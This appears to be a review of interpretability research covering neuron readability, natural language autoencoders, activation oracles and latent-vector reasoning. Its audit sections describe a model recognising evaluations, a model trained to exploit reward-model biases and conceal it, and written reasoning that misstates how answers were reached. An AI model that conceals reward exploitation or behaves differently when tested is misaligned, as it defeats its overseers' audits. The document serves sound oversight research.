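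This shows that a more readable model doesn't have to be larger or need more data. SoLU and weight sparsity restrict the network to make it readable and then have to recover the lost performance. Here, readability was a side effect of changes meant to improve learning, so readability and learning may have improved together. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts, which developers adopted in language models for other reasons, may similarly have made MLP activations sparser.

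Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. InceptionV1 is a small classifier of photographs, while a language model represents far more subjects, many of them rare. The toy model shares dimensions most under these conditions. The result does not show that every change that improves learning will make neurons more readable, or that neurons could be made still more readable without hurting performance.

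### Larger models and unusual text

Tigges and colleagues took their 2.9% figure from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) ran the same kind of test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, of which 17 were ordinary (dense) models and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, they measured how many neurons it had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

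In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
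| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For someone who wants to understand a whole prediction, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. Nobody can read 286,000 activations for one token, even if each has a clear label. Part of the rise may come from the test itself. Larger models usually have lower losses, so the 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute increase (0.087 for a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for a loss of 2.0). This seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. The count also covers everything that contributes to the prediction, whereas a single behaviour such as verb agreement can depend on a few hundred neurons.

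The same group questions how typical the Qwen result is. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and did not count its neurons. Including them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

The router can also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only legal text to an expert, every neuron in that expert will appear to specialise in law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. None of this tests Cammarata's 90% figure, which is about what neurons mean, not how many are needed. The group plans a separate labelling study to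 test it.

Another objection concerns the texts on which neurons are tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mostly for situations in which a model behaves unexpectedly, so explanations have to hold on unfamiliar inputs. It suggests testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), rare tokens that trigger odd behaviour, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

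This is distribution shift, applied to a neuron's description rather than to the model. Recursive generalisation makes the problem more serious, since a description is most likely to leave out a neuron's rarer offshoots. The texts that the agents wrote to activate neurons very strongly partly address the problem, because they were new. But the agents wrote them to match the description, so the texts could not reveal a function that the description had missed.

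The news report quotes criticism from three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

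Potts and Nanda were responding to the essay. Given the measurements that Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, published in November, "hunch" is too dismissive. Hilton's objection is harder to address, because a list of what each neuron does is far from an explanation of how thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that the essay offers no full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

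### Attention and the residual stream

All of this evidence concerns MLP neurons, and attention has no units of this kind. When Arora and colleagues held the neurons outside a circuit fixed, they left attention running normally, so their 200 neurons produce the right verb with the help of every attention head in the model. Like the transcoder method, RelP can't explain why a head attended to "secretaries" instead of "cars".

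Even if most neurons are readable, the residual stream may not be, because it could still be in superposition. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons that all write to the same 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has only one function. A neuron that adds "John" makes a clear contribution, but the next layer receives only the sum of all contributions so far.

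Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found some evidence that a given output has roughly the same meaning in most of them. If "John" had a different direction in every layer, a person would have to learn what the directions mean separately for each layer.

An experiment in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) suggests caution about any fixed dictionary of directions. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations, and two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. In these cases, neither the direction of a vector nor the effects of its parts determine its effect.

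Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them, so they show what later layers can do with a direction, but not how often those layers do this with the directions that neurons write. A neuron's activation also usually stays within a limited range, which may keep its effect stable. An experiment could settle this by adding the same neuron's output at several natural strengths, alone and together with the outputs of other active neurons, and checking whether its effect on the model stays the same.

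## Can a Transformer's internal states be put into words?

Labelling neurons or dictionary directions one at a time can produce thousands of labels for a single activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the whole activation in a few passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

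An NLA has an encoder, a code and a decoder, like a VAE, but its input is an activation and its code is text. After training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers have to work out what each latent means. They can read an NLA's code without this step, but what it says isn't necessarily true.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The method starts with a language model whose activations a researcher wants to read, the target model, and adds two modified copies of it.

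The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The rescaled activation h replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.

The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average of

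‖h − ĥ‖²

Every activation has length 1 in this comparison, so the description does not need to convey how long the original vector was.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because no gradient passes back through a choice of words. Descriptions that give a smaller reconstruction error get a higher reward.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

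During later training, a KL penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it would have produced after the warm start. This resembles the KL term of a VAE, except that the reference distribution depends on the activation. The verbaliser can therefore describe each activation differently without penalty, and the term mainly preserves its writing style.

### What the text loses

The warm start alone typically explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations. After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60–80%.

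Some loss is unavoidable, because a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, whereas 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can hold at most about 8,500, and ordinary English holds far less. The model may not use all of the missing variance, just as it may not use all the variance that an SAE misses. A description also covers only one layer and one token position, and it doesn't show how the model computed the activation.

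Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, using five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from context. Scores rose for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show progress during training but not that the tasks require an NLA.

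The researchers also tested whether the descriptions carried a hidden code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs also show compositional structure on word analogies and still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the target model.

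### Invented details and independent checks

Descriptions often contain false claims about the target model's input text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA produced a description that named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which cites Anthropic's results, 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

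Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

A reader can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but claims about the model's reasoning need other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several kinds.

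Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the description into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. When this worked, which was about half the time, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

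An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal states referred to Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

When a rigged calculator returned 492, the model still reported the correct answer, 491. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was using that instead of the calculator's result. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence an output, supported this account.

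In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applying the difference vector made the model give odd numbers more often. Since the edit did not name an answer, this is better evidence than the rhyme test that the description captured something that led to the choice.

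*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) accepts the causal link but argues for a weaker interpretation. The difference vector may act like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the model would respond to the vector whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

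### Results in audits

Developers mainly use NLAs to look for what a model represents but does not write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Such signs appeared in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state which only tracked artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way.

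The percentages also depend on how many tokens were sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens suggested it.

The clearest comparison with other tools comes from an auditing game. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way.

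Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search the data that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

The verbaliser in this game was a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from that knowledge and not from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it weakens the result as evidence that the NLA described the activation accurately.

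### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Suppose a verbaliser always writes "dog" for texts about law and "law" for texts about dogs, and the reconstructor swaps the two words back. The reconstruction is as good as it would be without the swaps, but a person who reads the description learns the wrong subject. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally that consistent relabellings leave every reconstruction score unchanged, so even a high score cannot be used to determine what a human reader will learn.

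*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that something similar can happen in practice. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with an ordinary warm start and one for which Claude had written deliberately false summaries.

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
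| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two were almost equally good at reconstructing activations, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible. It did remove text that didn't help with reconstruction. For example, when every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

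One likely explanation is that a few correct words account for most of the explained variance. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final passage, which describes that token, still explained 67% of the variance. The rest of the text could therefore be wrong without lowering the explained variance much. These NLAs were small. The one for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims but explained less of the variance (61%).

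Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions of activations in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Automated monitors had to rank a true account of a conversation above false ones. A score of 0% means they did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking. When the false accounts concerned other conversations, monitors for Qwen scored 58–74%. When the false accounts were close variants of the true one, a language model given the NLA's description scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions therefore identified which conversation an activation came from but gave little information about its details.

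A description would be most useful for facts that can't be determined from the conversation, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect this in the activations of both models, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither longer training nor a better design helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little of this information, but Denamganaï's probe shows that it was present in at least the two models tested there.

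Bazzani and Mossing's other results are more favourable. When they asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, with almost every phrasing of the question. The text contained the clues, but the model could not turn them into an explicit answer. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions may help stronger models less.

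Longer training kept improving reconstruction but made the descriptions less informative about historical periods and methods for solving mathematics problems. To reduce invented details, Bazzani and Mossing trained the NLA for 50 more steps with an added reward for verifiably true claims. Accuracy rose substantially, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts they injected into the activations. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

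### Asking questions about activations

Earlier methods trained a language model to answer questions about an activation rather than describe it. One approach, LatentQA, uses training questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden system prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks and found that they could answer questions well outside that mix, including questions about fine-tuned models whose activations they had never seen.

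Researchers can ask an oracle directly about deception or a user's occupation, but the question also gives the oracle a cue for a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists made-up and vague answers among the known faults. It also notes that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, in which case the answer reveals nothing else about the model's state.

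An NLA isn't given a question, so its output can include a possibility that nobody had thought of, as it did with the Russian answers. But it isn't clearly more accurate than an oracle. In Denamganaï's test with closely matched accounts, a monitor that read an oracle's answer scored 19%.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Another line of research does the opposite of NLAs, removing words from a computation that normally has them. Language models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. After each pass through the network, the model chooses a token, and the next position starts from that token's embedding. This resembles rounding to a codebook made up of the vocabulary, although attention can still draw on the earlier activations.

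*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last hidden vector directly back in as the next input, without rounding it to a token. Training begins with written reasoning steps and replaces them with vectors one stage at a time. The table gives results for GPT-2 on school mathematics (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles.

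| Task | Accuracy, no steps | Accuracy, written steps | Accuracy, Coconut | Tokens, written steps | Tokens, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25.0 | 8.2 |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 92.5 | 9.0 |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49.4 | 14.2 |

Hao and colleagues attributed the gain on ProsQA to parallel search, arguing that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one path. But in their own results, a model with the same staged training and no latent vectors reached 95.5%.

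Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, also found that Coconut and a later method called CODI almost always gave the same answers on both sets of puzzles when the latent steps were cut out. When training data was the same, the advantage over answering immediately almost disappeared. The latent steps did help with arithmetic, but written steps helped more. With Llama 3.2 1B as the base model, accuracy was 59.4% for written steps, 56.0% for CODI and 35.7% for Coconut.

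Earlier latent methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew beyond a billion parameters. LOTUS, from *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026), came within one percentage point of written reasoning on GSM8k with a three-billion-parameter model. It reserves a block of positions for each reasoning step and processes all the blocks in parallel, passing them through the same network several times. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster than writing compact equations and 6.9 times faster than writing the steps in ordinary language.

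In *LaTER* (2026), the model first explores in latent space, then writes out a derivation to check the result. Without extra training, this method raised Qwen3-14B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 70.0% to 73.3% and cut the tokens used from 15,730 to 10,661. With training, the score was 80.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the first gain is about one problem.

### Reading the latent steps

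Researchers usually read a latent vector by applying the model's output matrix to it and looking at the tokens with the highest scores. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for Coconut's successive vectors included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two intermediate results and the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions of this kind among the top ten tokens. They found one in 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, when they let numbers from the question fill in missing parts. For incorrectly answered problems, the share was 24–36%. Solutions taken from other problems appeared in only 2–8% of cases.

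They also tested solutions they had not known in advance. If a vector seemed to contain 10 × 3 = 30, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the vector's top number changed to match. With Coconut on GPT-2, they verified a whole solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate was up to 49 percentage points lower with Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B.

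In LOTUS, the output matrix recovers most of the expected steps and sometimes valid alternatives that were not in the training data. LOTUS is readable partly because it is trained to predict a token of the written solution at each latent position.

### The price of readable steps

The target model never uses an NLA's description, so its performance stays the same, but the explanations require extra computation. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The descriptions also contain some false details, and the target model's behaviour doesn't correct them because a wrong description has no effect on its answer.

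Written reasoning is slow because the model produces each token in turn. LOTUS's speed at nearly equal accuracy suggests that most of the delay comes from writing tokens one at a time. In the smaller models, however, replacing the words with vectors usually made arithmetic less accurate, so writing the reasoning in words can improve performance. The words are also an incomplete record of the computation, since models sometimes reach an answer in a different way from the one they write.

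In both lines of research, readability depends on the text that developers supply during training. An NLA trained on false summaries produced false descriptions, and the latent reasoners learned from written solutions. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without the written stages, its accuracy on GSM8k fell to 14.4%, while a model that answered immediately scored 16.5%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with a weaker tie to written language, may be much harder to read.
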